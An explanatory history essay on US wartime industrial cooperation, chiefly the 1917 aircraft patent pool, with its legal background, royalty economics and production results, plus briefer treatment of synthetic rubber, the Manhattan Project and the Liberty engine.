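# How the US government made rival firms cooperate in wartime: aircraft, synthetic rubber, the atomic bomb and the case of AI

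## What can rival firms pool, and what powers did the government have to make them?

Three times in the twentieth century, the United States government brought competing firms into a common war programme and got them to share what they would normally have kept to themselves. In 1917 the country was short of aircraft. The army had ordered 366 the year before and received 64, according to Alex Roland's *Model Research*, published by NASA. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal body founded in 1915, brokered a patent agreement among Wright-Martin, Curtiss and other manufacturers. In the Second World War the country ran short of rubber after Japan overran South-East Asia, which had supplied most of it. The Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation created in 1940, paid for synthetic rubber plants and had the four big tyre makers (Goodyear, Firestone, Goodrich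 and U.S. Rubber) build and run them, while oil and chemical companies supplied the ingredients. The Manhattan Project, which the army took over from a civilian research office during 1942, needed enriched uranium and plutonium for an atomic bomb, but neither existed in more than laboratory amounts. DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman were among the firms that operated its plants.

### Patents, know-how, plants and staff

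Patents are the easiest thing for rivals to share, because the information in them is already public. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *U.S. v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933), described a patent as one side of a bargain. An inventor may keep a discovery secret and profit from it indefinitely, or may receive an exclusive right in return for disclosing it in enough detail for others in the trade to follow. Firms that license patents to one another are therefore exchanging permission to use inventions. Two firms that may use each other's patents have a cross-licence. Several owners that license one another, or a common body, on set terms have a patent pool.

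Know-how is the technical knowledge that patents leave out, such as the recipe that works, the temperature at which a reactor fouls, and what has already been tried. A patent licence does not transfer it. A company also cannot take back know-how once it has explained its process to a competitor, whereas a patent licence can lapse.

Firms can share plants by making a rival's design in their own factory or by running a factory that somebody else owns. The two later programmes usually used government-owned, contractor-operated plants, which the government paid for and private firms ran. Firms can also share staff, who have know-how that nobody has written down, but a firm that lends its best engineers loses their work while they are away.

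The three programmes drew on these in very different proportions.

| | Aircraft, from 1917 | Synthetic rubber, from 1940 | Manhattan Project, from 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patents** | Nearly all the members' airframe patents, but not engines | Shared by agreement among firms in the programme | Rights in new inventions went largely to the government, not to other contractors |
| **Know-how** | Little; one maker's design could go to another for a fee | Extensive: a common recipe and a steady exchange of technical reports | Passed between firms only where a task required it |
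| **Plants** | None | Government-owned, run by the firms | Government-owned, run by the firms |
| **Staff** | None | Joint research, but most people stayed with their employers | Firms and universities released people to the project's laboratories and plants |

The aircraft pool comprised 130 patents in 1917, according to the economist George Bittlingmayer's *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (1988). The rubber programme, which ran until 1953, left some 8,000 technical reports on meetings, research, processes and tyre tests, which the Library of Congress describes in *The Synthetic Rubber Project*. In the Manhattan Project, the army enforced compartmentalisation, the security rule that each person or firm learns only what its own task requires, so firms could work towards the same bomb while knowing little about one another's processes.

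### Why patents lead to deadlock, and why rivals hesitate to end it

A patent entitles its owner to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but doesn't entitle the owner to make it. The difference matters when one product contains many inventions. The Wright brothers' patent of 1906 covered a way of keeping an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and the brothers claimed that it extended to any mechanism that moved the two wing edges in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, and in 1916 he received a patent on a flying boat that had them. The courts generally sided with the Wrights, so a manufacturer who wanted flaps had to deal with two patent owners, and Curtiss could need a competitor's consent to build the machine he had patented.

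Separate patent owners also tend to charge more than is good even for themselves. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the reason in 1838. Suppose makers could sell 100 aircraft with no royalty, and one fewer for every $10 of royalty per aircraft. A single owner of all the patents would earn the most by charging $500 per aircraft. Makers would sell 50 aircraft, and the owner would earn $25,000.

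Suppose instead that nine owners hold the same patents, and each can block production and sets its royalty alone. Each ignores the sales the other eight lose when it raises its royalty. Each ends up charging $100 per aircraft, or $900 in all, so ten aircraft sell and the nine owners together earn $9,000. (With *n* owners, the total royalty is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the royalty at which sales would stop, which here is $1,000.) A joint licence at $500 would leave the owners and the buyers better off.

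In real disputes this arithmetic is less certain, because nobody knows at the outset which patents a court will uphold or how much they cover. A patent holder's demand is also harder to refuse once a manufacturer has bought tools and hired workers. Using a patent to block others, or to extract a high price from those who cannot do without it, is called hold-up.

A pool would remove the difficulty, but it could expose its members to antitrust suits. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The government can prosecute, and private parties can sue for three times their loss. Bittlingmayer explains that a pool's effect on competition depends largely on how the patents relate to one another. If they are complements, so that a maker needs all of them, a joint licence suppresses no competition. If they are substitutes, meaning different ways of doing the same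 job, a pool lets owners who would normally undercut each other agree on a high royalty, which has the effect of a price-fixing cartel. Some analysts regard even a pool of substitutes as harmless so long as the members charge one another nothing and put no limits on price or output.

In practice it is hard to tell which sort a pool is. A settlement that avoids a lawsuit may also preserve a patent that a court would have thrown out. The aircraft makers' agreement came under suspicion at once. The Justice Department examined it in October 1917 and found it lawful, but *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper presented to the Business History Conference, describes accusations of illegal restraint and resulting investigations that continued well into the 1920s. Exchanging know-how can also restrain competition, because competitors who discuss costs and production plans can easily discuss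 prices too.

### Orders, capital and indemnity

The government's most obvious power over firms came from being their customer. In a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, that buyer can push down the price and set other terms. American makers of military aircraft had almost no other customers.

Congress added compulsion with *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* of 4 March 1917. In wartime, the President could place orders for ships or war material, including aircraft, that a firm had to accept and put ahead of all its other work, at a reasonable price he determined. If the firm refused, he could immediately take possession of all or part of its factory. He could also requisition a factory whose owner had no government contract. These powers could secure output and buildings, but they were less useful for obtaining know-how, since a seized factory is worth little without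 the people who understand how to run it.

In the Second World War the government provided capital on a large scale. On 28 June 1940 Congress authorised the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, to create companies that would acquire strategic materials, including the Rubber Reserve Company. A tyre maker that built a synthetic rubber plant under this arrangement did not have to risk its own money on a product whose market might disappear when the war ended. The government also used many cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which it repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee that did not change with those costs.

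Research needed its own form of contract. The Office of Scientific Research and Development was the civilian agency that ran the atomic bomb project until the end of 1942. It directed work from Washington and left private contractors to do it (Owens 1994, *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*). Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, explained after the war that a research contract could not specify a result or go out to competitive bidding. The contractor had only to apply its skill to the problem and report what it found, and the government paid whether or not the problem was solved. Owens contrasts this contracting authority with that of the War Industries Board, the mobilisation agency of the First World War, whose power he calls "little more than advisory".

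The government could also help a firm that feared being sued by offering an indemnity, a promise to bear losses or legal claims that would otherwise fall on the contractor. DuPont received one for the hazards of making plutonium. In other cases the contractor had to indemnify the government. When the shipbuilder William Cramp & Sons contracted in 1908 and 1911 to build destroyers for the navy, it had to indemnify the government against every patent claim that might arise from the ships. That arrangement led to the most important change in the law.

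### Taking a patent, or merely using it

The government can take private property for public use if it pays for it, a procedure called condemnation. The Congressional Research Service (1989) says this power covers patents. In an act of March 1917, Congress gave the secretaries of war and the navy $1,000,000 to secure basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". The money was for "governmental and civil purposes", so the government could have opened a patent acquired with it to the whole industry, not just to military suppliers. If a patent's validity was before the courts, Congress required the seller to post a bond and to repay the price if the patent was finally held invalid.

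A milder course lets the owner keep the patent but not use it to obstruct the government. The U.S. Congress (1910) took a step in this direction with an act approved on 25 June. An owner whose invention was "used by the United States" without a licence "may recover reasonable compensation" by suing in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government. The act did not mention contractors, though private firms did much of the government's work.

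The omission caused little trouble for some years. The navy read the Supreme Court's decision in *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912) as protecting its suppliers too, so it ordered the patented equipment it needed and settled with the owners later. Then the owners of patents on the Curtis marine turbine sued Cramp over the engines in its destroyers. Cramp replied that the act of 1910 had given the government an automatic licence to use every patent, and that a builder working for the government shared in it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument on 4 March 1918 in *Cramp & Sons v. Curtis Turbine Co.*, which left contractors open to suit. Congress had passed the act, according to its title, "to provide additional protection for owners of patents", and the justices would not read it as a general licence to use patented inventions.

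This came eleven months into the war. On 20 April the Acting Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Senate that manufacturers now faced injunctions, royalties and punitive damages, and were "reluctant to take contracts that may bring such severe consequences". Congress put the remedy into the naval appropriations act for the fiscal year 1919, *An act making appropriations for the naval service*, approved on 1 July 1918. The act changed only a few words of the earlier rule. It extended the rule to contractors by covering an invention "used or manufactured by or for the United States". It also replaced "may recover" with a provision that the owner's remedy "shall be" a suit against the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation", so the owner could no longer sue the manufacturer.

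In *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice Taft wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the law's purpose was to relieve the contractor of every kind of liability for infringement, so that firms would supply what the war required without fear of inventors' claims. The government became the contractor's "indemnitor". The case concerned 810 cargo beams, used for unloading ships, which contractors had made for the government to a patented design. The patent's owner had no claim against the manufacturers for beams made after 1 July 1918, and the Court sent the case back to establish how many of these there were and what a reasonable royalty would have been.

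The protection was less complete than Taft's language suggests. The act ruled out an injunction, but Bittlingmayer points out that government contracts customarily kept a "save harmless" clause, which shifted the cost of a Court of Claims award back to the manufacturer. Bittlingmayer dates the contractors' freedom to use any patent on government work from 1917. That matches how the navy read the law at the time, but the *Cramp* decision showed that reading to be wrong. Contractors did not have secure protection until July 1918, almost a year after the aircraft makers had formed their pool.

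During the Second World War, contractors were using patents they had licensed at royalty rates set for peacetime sales. Those rates could bring patent owners a windfall once the government ordered in wartime quantities, and the government ultimately paid the royalties. Congress responded with the Royalty Adjustment Act of 1942. The U.S. Supreme Court later said the Act was meant chiefly to lower such royalties from pre-war rates to rates appropriate to the volume of wartime production.

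The rule of 1918 survives as section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*. It now expressly includes contractors and subcontractors who act with the government's "authorization or consent". Congress extended the rule to copyright in 1960, to protected plant varieties in 1970 and to the layouts of semiconductor chips in 1988. The section applies only to work done by or for the government, so a firm that uses a patent to supply private customers still needs a licence. It does not cover trade secrets, so it gives the government no comparable right to a company's recipes or operating data.

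## What did the aircraft makers agree in 1917, and why did they sign?

### The Wright patent and the demand of December 1916

The aircraft makers formed their pool in July 1917, after fighting over patents for eight years. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder and racer, came to aviation because Alexander Graham Bell was paying for flying experiments and needed someone who could make light, powerful engines. Bell's group knew of the Wright brothers' patent but had doubts about their method of twisting the wings. Bell suggested hinged flaps, or ailerons, which French builders had already tried, and Curtiss flew with them in 1908. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and Orville, the surviving brother, won in 1914. By 1915 every aeroplane had ailerons, as Bittlingmayer notes, so the ruling gave the owner of the Wright patent a claim on the whole industry.

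Curtiss kept building anyway. Ron Katznelson and John Howells point out on the Oxford University Press blog (2014) that the Wright side never obtained an injunction against his factory. Curtiss also looked for ways round the judgment. In 1914 he repaired, altered and flew a machine that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had built in 1903, hoping to show that manned flight had been possible before the Wrights' invention. His lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, had defended Henry Ford against George Selden, who claimed to hold the patent on the automobile. Crisp took a simpler approach and had Curtiss slightly change how the ailerons were controlled, which forced the Wright company to start a new suit.

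Orville Wright sold out in October 1915 to a group of New York investors, whose company became Wright-Martin. *The Patent Pool*, a history on a website about the Wright brothers, puts the price they paid for the patent between $250,000 and $500,000, while Roland's NASA history puts it above $1,000,000. To recover the money, Wright-Martin wrote to the other manufacturers on 18 December 1916. It asked for 5 per cent of the price of every aeroplane, whether the wings twisted or had ailerons, and at least $10,000 a year from each firm. The minimum was hardest on small firms. One that sold five aircraft a year at $10,000 each would have owed 20 per cent of its sales.

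The *New York Times* reported the $10,000 figure on 19 December 1916 and quoted Wright-Martin's president: "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." The patent lawyer Matt Levy cited this report in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015) in reply to Katznelson and Howells, who had questioned whether the company ever made the demand, since later historians took it from two government letters. The report seems to show that it did. Bittlingmayer, relying on later testimony and a court record, describes the demand as $1,000 an aircraft, which some firms paid. The two versions are compatible, because a firm that built ten aircraft a year and paid the minimum would have paid $1,000 on each. Curtiss was also asking for royalties on his own patents.

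### Seven months of pressure

The armed services expected manufacturers to add the royalty to their prices. In late December officials of the War and Navy departments took the problem to Charles Walcott, the secretary of the Smithsonian, who headed the NACA's executive committee. Congress had set up the NACA to direct research, with no authority over the aircraft business, but Walcott was good at dealing with Congress.

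His committee discussed the matter on 11 January 1917. Michael Pupin, a professor at Columbia University, proposed that Congress change the law to allow compulsory licences, which would let manufacturers use a patent whether or not its owner agreed. Two days later Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, formally asked the NACA to suggest a course of action. On 1 February the committee decided to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. Before writing to the President, its members met Wright-Martin, which was willing to sell. Someone at the meeting also suggested a cross-licence like the one the car makers had adopted after the Selden case.

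Walcott wrote to President Wilson on 5 February to ask for the purchase money. Lemuel Padgett, chairman of the House Committee on Naval Affairs, attached a rider to the naval appropriations bill, and by early March Congress had provided the $1,000,000 and the power to condemn patents. On 20 February, before the bill became law, the NACA asked the leading manufacturers to list the patents they owned.

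On 22 March Walcott put a plan to them. He said that the services would need 4,000 aircraft a year by 1919, and that he regarded legal action as a last resort. Each manufacturer would pay $200 per aircraft, of which Wright-Martin would get $135. *The Patent Pool* describes the offer as 1.25 per cent of the price. If both figures are right, the NACA was assuming a price of about $16,000. Wright-Martin's own terms would have brought it $800 on such an aircraft, so the plan gave it about a sixth of what it had asked. Walcott could not estimate what the two companies would earn in total. On 24 March he suggested to the Secretary of War that the government might prefer to buy them out for $1,000,000 each, twice what Congress had provided.

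The United States entered the war in April. Army and navy planners first asked for 3,000 aircraft, but the figure rose to 20,000 or more after French and British missions arrived. At $135 per aircraft, Wright-Martin would have earned $2.7 million on 20,000 aircraft. The manufacturers' talks over the exact terms broke down.

The larger programme also required the car makers' factories, and the car makers were wary. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *The 1919 Aircraft Year Book* (1919), they knew of the unsettled aircraft suits and had learned from the Selden litigation to avoid contracts that a patent dispute might delay or cancel. They needed access to every airframe patent that might cause trouble, which a private deal between Wright-Martin and Curtiss would not have given them.

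The NACA then enlarged its subcommittee on patents, adding Crisp, who was Curtiss's lawyer, and a lawyer for Wright-Martin to balance him. On 14 June the executive committee set a ceiling on royalties, which in the final agreement was $2,000,000 for each of the two companies. According to *The Patent Pool*, both companies accepted the pool that month and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

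Much of the agreement was still unsettled when the subcommittee met the manufacturers on 10 July, according to minutes that NASA later printed. The main dispute was whether it should cover engines. Crisp had left them out of his draft, partly because Wright-Martin built the French Hispano-Suiza engine under a contract that did not allow it to license others. Inglis Uppercue, president of the Aeromarine company, called the omission a vital mistake. The meeting voted eight to four to include engines, and two officials stated for the record that the government wanted them included. A small committee that included Wright-Martin's general manager then redrafted the text, and the version that reached the NACA's executive committee on 12 July did not cover engines.

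So government pressure could lower the price of a patent that Wright-Martin owned, but it could not make Wright-Martin license rights that its French partner had reserved, and nobody was willing to delay the whole agreement over them. The Burgess Company was in a similar position with the patents of J. W. Dunne, an English designer of tailless aircraft. Burgess had an exclusive licence but owed Dunne's side 1 per cent, which made it too expensive to pass the rights on. It promised only to try to get better terms.

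### The terms

The manufacturers founded the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917 to run the pool. Its eight charter members included Wright-Martin, Curtiss and Burgess. The Fisher Body Corporation, which made car bodies, joined within months.

Each member licensed its airframe patents to all the others. It paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. The association divided the $200 as follows.

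| | Wright-Martin | Curtiss | Association | Aircraft needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Until Wright-Martin had received $2 million** | $135 | $40 | $25 | 14,815 |
| **Then, until Curtiss had received $2 million** | nothing | $175 | $25 | 8,043 more |

The first number in the last column is $2,000,000 divided by $135. By that point Curtiss would have collected about $593,000 at $40 an aircraft, and would need another $1.4 million, at the later rate of $175, to reach its limit. Both companies would therefore have reached their limits after 22,858 aircraft, roughly the number the Allies were asking for. If production were slower, payments to Wright-Martin would stop when its patent expired in May 1923, and payments to Curtiss would stop when the Curtiss patent expired in October 1933. Rear Admiral D. W. Taylor had argued at the July meeting that Wright-Martin should get nothing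 once its patent had expired.

The association spent its $25 on running costs, on buying aircraft patents and on developing the industry, and returned any surplus to the members.

Members also gave up their claims against one another for past infringement. Curtiss gained most from this, because he had kept building aircraft after losing in court. His lawyer, Crisp, had drafted the agreement.

A separate clause let the government order one member's design from another member, who then paid the designer 1 per cent of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for any one model. On a $16,000 aircraft this came to $160, so the designer would reach the limit after about 313 aircraft. According to the association's yearbook, the designer also had to supply full plans and specifications, so the second manufacturer got some of the designer's know-how. The members later dropped the clause.

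Future patents went into the pool automatically, normally without a royalty. An owner who thought an invention deserved payment could take the claim to three arbitrators, with no appeal to the courts. The association's board chose one arbitrator, the owner chose another, and those two chose the third. They could award a royalty if the invention did something new to the industry, made a known idea commercially usable for the first time, was otherwise a radical departure from earlier practice, or had cost enough to develop or buy.

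The test proved strict. Bittlingmayer reports that of the 750 patents in the pool in 1935, owners had taken 159 to arbitration since 1929. The arbitrators refused payment for 87 and awarded it for 51. Of the $4,360,000 in royalties the pool had paid out by 1933, Wright-Martin and Curtiss (or their successors) had received $2,000,000 each, and everyone else had shared the remaining $360,000.

A member could leave at any time, but the patents it had put into the pool stayed there. It therefore gained little by leaving except the right to keep its later inventions to itself. Members could also license patents to outsiders, as long as outsiders got no better terms than members did.

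The founders had to keep the two big patent owners from controlling the association. Any responsible manufacturer of aircraft, engines or parts could join, as could any firm with a government order for at least ten aircraft or engines. No firm could own more than one share. Three trustees held the votes for the first five years. Crisp represented Wright-Martin and Curtiss, and Albert Flint of the L.W.F. Engineering Company represented the other members. The third trustee was Joseph Ames, a physicist who sat on the NACA and had no stake in the industry.

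Newspapers still attacked the "aircraft trust" in August 1917, and the $200 charge continued to cause anger even after three patent lawyers consulted by the Bureau of Aircraft Production found the Wright and Curtiss patents valid and the royalties due. The Secretary of the Navy then proposed halving the royalties and again raised the possibility of condemnation. On 19 April 1918 the members signed a supplemental agreement making the cut. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association presented it as a saving it had offered the government because production had grown so much, but since condemnation had again been threatened, the offer can't have been entirely voluntary.

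In return, the War and Navy departments promised to pay the reduced royalty on aircraft they built themselves or ordered from firms outside the association. When the government failed to pay, the association sued and won.

Halving the royalties doubled the number of aircraft needed to reach the limits. If the rate had been $67.50 an aircraft from the start, Wright-Martin would have needed 29,630 aircraft to reach its $2,000,000 limit. By the association's count, its members built 13,943 aircraft under the agreement up to the end of 1918. At the original rate, that would have left Wright-Martin only 872 aircraft short of the limit.

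### Why the two patent owners accepted

Wright-Martin had asked for a royalty of $800 on a $16,000 aircraft but settled for $135, which was later halved. Bittlingmayer attributes the timing of the agreement and the modest royalties mainly to the threat of government action. If the government had condemned the patents, the company would have received compensation, but someone else would have set the price, and Congress had provided only $1,000,000 for all the patents together. The company's other prospects were poor. Its patent had six years left, Curtiss's altered ailerons meant another lawsuit, and the company depended on the government for orders.

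Katznelson and Howells see this as an abuse of monopsony, the power of a sole buyer. They point out in their piece for Oxford University Press that the pool cut the royalty on the Wright patent to about 1 per cent in the same year that Congress, in the Trading with the Enemy Act, treated 5 per cent as fair for a single enemy-owned patent. *The Patent Wars*, a summary of their research, adds that the military was paying 18 per cent on machine guns. They also deny that patents had held up production.

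Their comparison of percentages is fair, but it leaves out the volume. On 20,000 aircraft at $16,000 each, 5 per cent would have come to $16 million, for a patent that had cost the investors about $1 million at most. Even the capped payment was at least roughly twice what the investors had paid. Bittlingmayer defends the government's position by arguing that, in a war, a patent owner can demand much of the difference between what an aircraft costs to make and what the country would pay rather than go without. On this argument, inventors who had bargained with the government beforehand would have got far less. But the government was both the buyer and the one deciding what such a bargain would have looked like.

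### When a firm prefers to share for nothing

The threat of condemnation explains the price, but not why the members gave up royalties on nearly all their other patents, including future ones. Bittlingmayer works out when a firm would choose to do this. He starts from the fact that royalties waste some of a patent's value by discouraging makers from using it.

Take three firms, each with some patents, and look at the choice from firm 1's side.

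- *b*ᵢⱼ is the benefit that firm *i* would get from free use of firm *j*'s patents. So *b*₂₁ is what firm 1's patents are worth to firm 2.
- α is the share of the benefit from its patents that a firm manages to collect from the others in royalties.
- β is the share of the benefit from other firms' patents that it keeps for itself after paying their royalties.
- Δ*b*₁₁ is the loss firm 1 suffers because its own patents are worth less to it once rivals can use them freely. It goes in as a positive number.

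If everyone charges royalties, firm 1 collects α(*b*₂₁ + *b*₃₁) and keeps β(*b*₁₂ + *b*₁₃). If everyone shares freely, it collects nothing and loses Δ*b*₁₁, but it keeps the whole of *b*₁₂ + *b*₁₃. It does better from free sharing when

α(*b*₂₁ + *b*₃₁) + Δ*b*₁₁ < (1 − β)(*b*₁₂ + *b*₁₃).

The left side is what the firm gives up, and the right side is what it gains by no longer paying.

Suppose that α and β are both 3/8, so that royalties waste a quarter of the benefits, that every firm's patents are worth 1 to each of the others, and that Δ*b*₁₁ is zero. Under free sharing, firm 1 gives up 3/8 × 2 = 0.75 in royalties and gains 5/8 × 2 = 1.25. Its total rises from 1.5 to 2, as do the totals of the other two firms. At these values of α and β, a firm will want free sharing as long as other firms' patents are worth more than 60 per cent as much to it as its own are to them (3/8 divided by 5/8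 is 0.6).

A firm with somewhat better patents than its rivals can therefore still gain from sharing, but one with much better patents will refuse unless the others compensate it. If firm 1's patents in the example were instead worth 5 to each of the others, it would give up 3/8 × 10 = 3.75 to gain the same 1.25, leaving it 2.5 worse off. The other two would each gain 3, so they could pay firm 1 the 2.5 it loses and still have 3.5 left between them. Bittlingmayer thinks the payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss probably served this purpose.

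In 1917 the term Δ*b*₁₁ was probably small. The government wanted more aircraft than all the firms together could build, so a firm was unlikely to lose many sales if a competitor copied its best features. In peacetime it would have lost more, making free sharing less attractive.

The manufacturers did not reach an agreement without the government, even though they seemed to have much to gain from one. An earlier association, which they formed in February 1917, did not try to solve the patent problem. One obstacle was the number of royalties to negotiate. Eight firms make 28 pairs, and if each firm set a royalty for each of the others, there would be 56.

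A harder obstacle was dividing the gain. Suppose that each of the three equal firms also gets a benefit of 1 from its own patents, so that free sharing is worth 9 in all. An even split would give each firm 3. But two firms that shared only with each other would have 4 between them, so the third could demand up to 5 before the other two would do better without it. If a product is useless unless its maker can use every patent, a single owner could try to demand nearly everything. These numbers don't determine what split the firms will agree on. In 1917 the NACA proposed a figure, and the government's power to condemn the patents made it harder to refuse.

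The members had to commit their future patents for the same reason. If they had pooled only existing ones, each would have had a reason to keep its next good invention out and charge for it while still using everyone else's. The pool would have broken up as the old patents expired. Arbitration addressed the opposite worry, that a firm might make a great discovery and regret having joined.

Bittlingmayer also offers a reason why the pool left out engines. An engine usually depended on one patent, or on a group of patents from a single inventor, and aircraft makers often bought engines from a supplier, so there was less danger that several owners would block one another and less need for a pool. The July minutes partly support this, because Crisp said that the engine patents in common use were not basic ones. But most of those voting wanted engines included, as did the government, and the first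 reason Crisp gave for leaving them out was Wright-Martin's contract with Hispano-Suiza.

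## Did the 1917 pool produce aircraft, and had patents been in the way?

### Did the lawsuits hold the industry back?

Writers on patents have often cited the aircraft pool as an example of government rescuing an industry from its own patents. The legal scholar Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, disputes this view and collects examples of it. The law professor Michael Heller wrote that gridlock among patent owners "almost ended flight in its earliest days". A *New Yorker* columnist thought that without Congress "we might still be flying around in blimps". The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser wrote that the Wright patent let its owners block Curtiss from producing aeroplanes, and suggested that output surged once the pool settled the dispute.

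He relied largely on Katznelson and Howells (2015), *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*. They argue that patents kept nobody out of a market in which the government was the main customer. They also argue that officials invented the hold-up to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation, then used the threat of condemnation to push royalties down and get the firms' technology for almost nothing.

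Their claim that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing is nearly right. According to Barnett's chronology, a judge granted a preliminary injunction against Curtiss in January 1910, but Curtiss posted a bond and the appeal court suspended the order in June. The Wright company won a permanent injunction in January 1914, but Curtiss avoided it by altering his ailerons. Court orders therefore restrained him for a few months at most in eight years of litigation. Between 1909 and 1917 he sold 232 aircraft to the American armed services, while the Wright company and its successor sold 26.

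Barnett also points to the number of new manufacturers, which was at least 23 in 1909, 52 in 1910 and 64 in 1911, all while the suit was pending. But the number then fell every year, to 19 in 1914, when the Wright company won its appeal, so the figures are consistent with either side's argument. Most of the newcomers can't have built much. In *Wings of War*, a sympathetic account of the wartime programme, Knappen (1920) counted only six or seven firms that had really done anything before the United States entered the war.

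The evidence from patenting is weaker still. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, which summarises Katznelson and Howells's findings, patents rose along with production and investment in the years before 1917. Meyer's preliminary study of some 14,000 patents from many countries, *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025), found that filings rose sharply from 1906 to 1910, then fell sharply and stayed low during the war. The fall was steepest among French and German inventors. An American lawsuit probably had little to do with either the rise or the fall.

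Katznelson and Howells have a better argument in the act of 1910, which a federal appeals court read in 1914 as protecting government contractors from patent suits. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until March 1918, so when the aircraft makers signed the pool, Wright-Martin would have had trouble getting a court to stop an army order. But the act protected only government work, and from 1914 to 1916 most aircraft sales were to other customers. By Barnett's figures, the military accounted for 31 per cent of sales in 1914, 15 per cent in 1915, 35 per cent in 1916 and 94 per cent in 1917.

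Matt Levy's rebuttal for Patent Progress adds complaints from the time to the report of Wright-Martin's $10,000 demand. A newspaper reported in 1914 that aviation had been "dormant" since the Wright decision and that everyone in the industry was afraid to move. The magazine *Aero World* called the 1916 terms "practically prohibitive" for most American builders. Levy was counsel to a trade association with an interest in patent reform, but the quotations are still evidence that people in the business were worried. They don't show that anyone gave up building an aircraft as a result.

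Tom Crouch, a biographer of the Wrights, thinks there is little solid evidence that the patent suits did serious harm. In a 2015 review quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he blames America's lag in aviation on a lack of money. Between 1908 and 1913 the German government spent $28,000,000 on aviation and the American government $435,000, which put the United States thirteenth in the world, behind Chile, Greece and Brazil. The European powers had research laboratories and offered large prizes for faster and higher-flying machines, while American pilots mostly performed at shows in old-fashioned biplanes. American output after the war supports his view. It fell from over 14,000 aircraft in 1918 to 263 in 1922, even though the pool had ended the patent dispute.

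Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) treats the patent fight as one cause among several. The army had left aviation to its Signal Corps, which had few resources and no clear idea of what it wanted to buy.

On this evidence, the standard account is wrong about the years before 1917. American aviation was backward mainly because hardly anyone was buying aircraft. The case for the government's intervention in 1917 is narrower. The aircraft programme needed car makers, who were wary of the unsettled patent suits, though the main source for their wariness is the pool's own association. The two main patent owners may also have needed the government's approval to settle. Barnett cites a report that the Wright company tried to end the dispute in 1916 by merging with Curtiss, but gave up for fear of antitrust law.

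### What the programme delivered

In June 1917 the public heard that the country would build a fleet of 20,000 aircraft that would decide the war. Congress appropriated $640 million on 24 July, the day the manufacturers founded their association. That money ran out, and the programme needed another $884 million, according to Bradsher's National Archives article *Penguins Don't Fly*.

By Knappen's account, the United States had about 60 military aircraft and had never built a combat aeroplane for use over land. It now proposed to keep 4,500 aircraft at the front, when Britain and France together had managed no more than 2,000 after three years of fighting.

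In the table below, the planned numbers of trainers and combat aircraft come from the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, the planned strength at the front from Knappen, and the deliveries to France from the aviation site flyingmachines.ru. The DH-4 was a British two-seater for observation and bombing, and the Liberty was the American engine that powered it.

| | Planned in 1917 | Result |
|---|---|---|
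| **Training aircraft** | More than 9,000 | 8,567 built by the end of 1918 |
| **Combat aircraft** | More than 20,000 | 4,587 DH-4s built by the end of 1918, and few others |
| **Combat aircraft at the front** | 4,500 | 1,213 DH-4s delivered to France |
| **Liberty engines** | 22,500 | About 13,500 built by the armistice |

The programme nearly met its target for trainers. Curtiss had been making them for the British before the United States entered the war, so it had a finished design and workers who knew how to build it. No American firm was as ready to build a combat aircraft. Even if every DH-4 delivered to France had reached the front, there would have been about a quarter of the number planned.

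The aircraft also came late. The first squadron of American-built aircraft with American engines and crews crossed the lines on 2 August 1918, according to Roads to the Great War (2022), and no American-built fighter reached France. A week after that flight, senators asked Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, whether American forces abroad were using any combat aircraft built in the United States, and he said he did not know.

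Production rose fast in 1918. Factories finished 15 DH-4s in April, 336 in June and 1,097 in October. Knappen argued that the programme would have triumphed in the spring of 1919, and the October figure makes this plausible, at least in terms of quantity. The association stated that the services had received 16,000 combat aircraft before the armistice. That can't be right, since by its own count its members had built only 13,943 aircraft of every kind by the end of 1918.

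Many of the early DH-4s were also badly made, according to testimony given in 1918 to a Senate subcommittee and to Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice who investigated the programme for the government. Hughes's *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation* (1919) summarises testimony from navy officers who tested four DH-4s at Miami, found defective workmanship and refused others already crated for France. The commander of a squadron on Long Island said that only 8 of his 20 officers would risk flying the aircraft. John Ryan, who had taken charge of production in spring 1918, had better reports from France and understood that three squadrons had gone up to the front there.

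### The Liberty engine

The most successful part of the programme, the Liberty engine, was outside the patent agreement. In May 1917 the Aircraft Production Board, the government body overseeing the effort, wanted a powerful engine that car makers could produce in quantity. It asked the engineers Jesse Vincent of the car maker Packard and Elbert Hall of Hall-Scott, which already made aircraft engines, to design one. According to *Liberty 12 Model A*, they completed the preliminary design between 29 and 31 May, six weeks before the manufacturers met to debate whether the pool should cover engines.

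They could work so quickly because much of the research already existed. Vincent had spent two years developing aircraft engines at Packard, where he had built several twelve-cylinder models, collected a large amount of data and assembled an experienced laboratory staff. He and Hall also kept to proven parts and principles. They designed versions with four, six, eight and twelve cylinders, and the first eight-cylinder engine was ready in early July. The army soon settled on the 400-horsepower twelve-cylinder version. Packard's know-how went into an engine that its competitors would also make.

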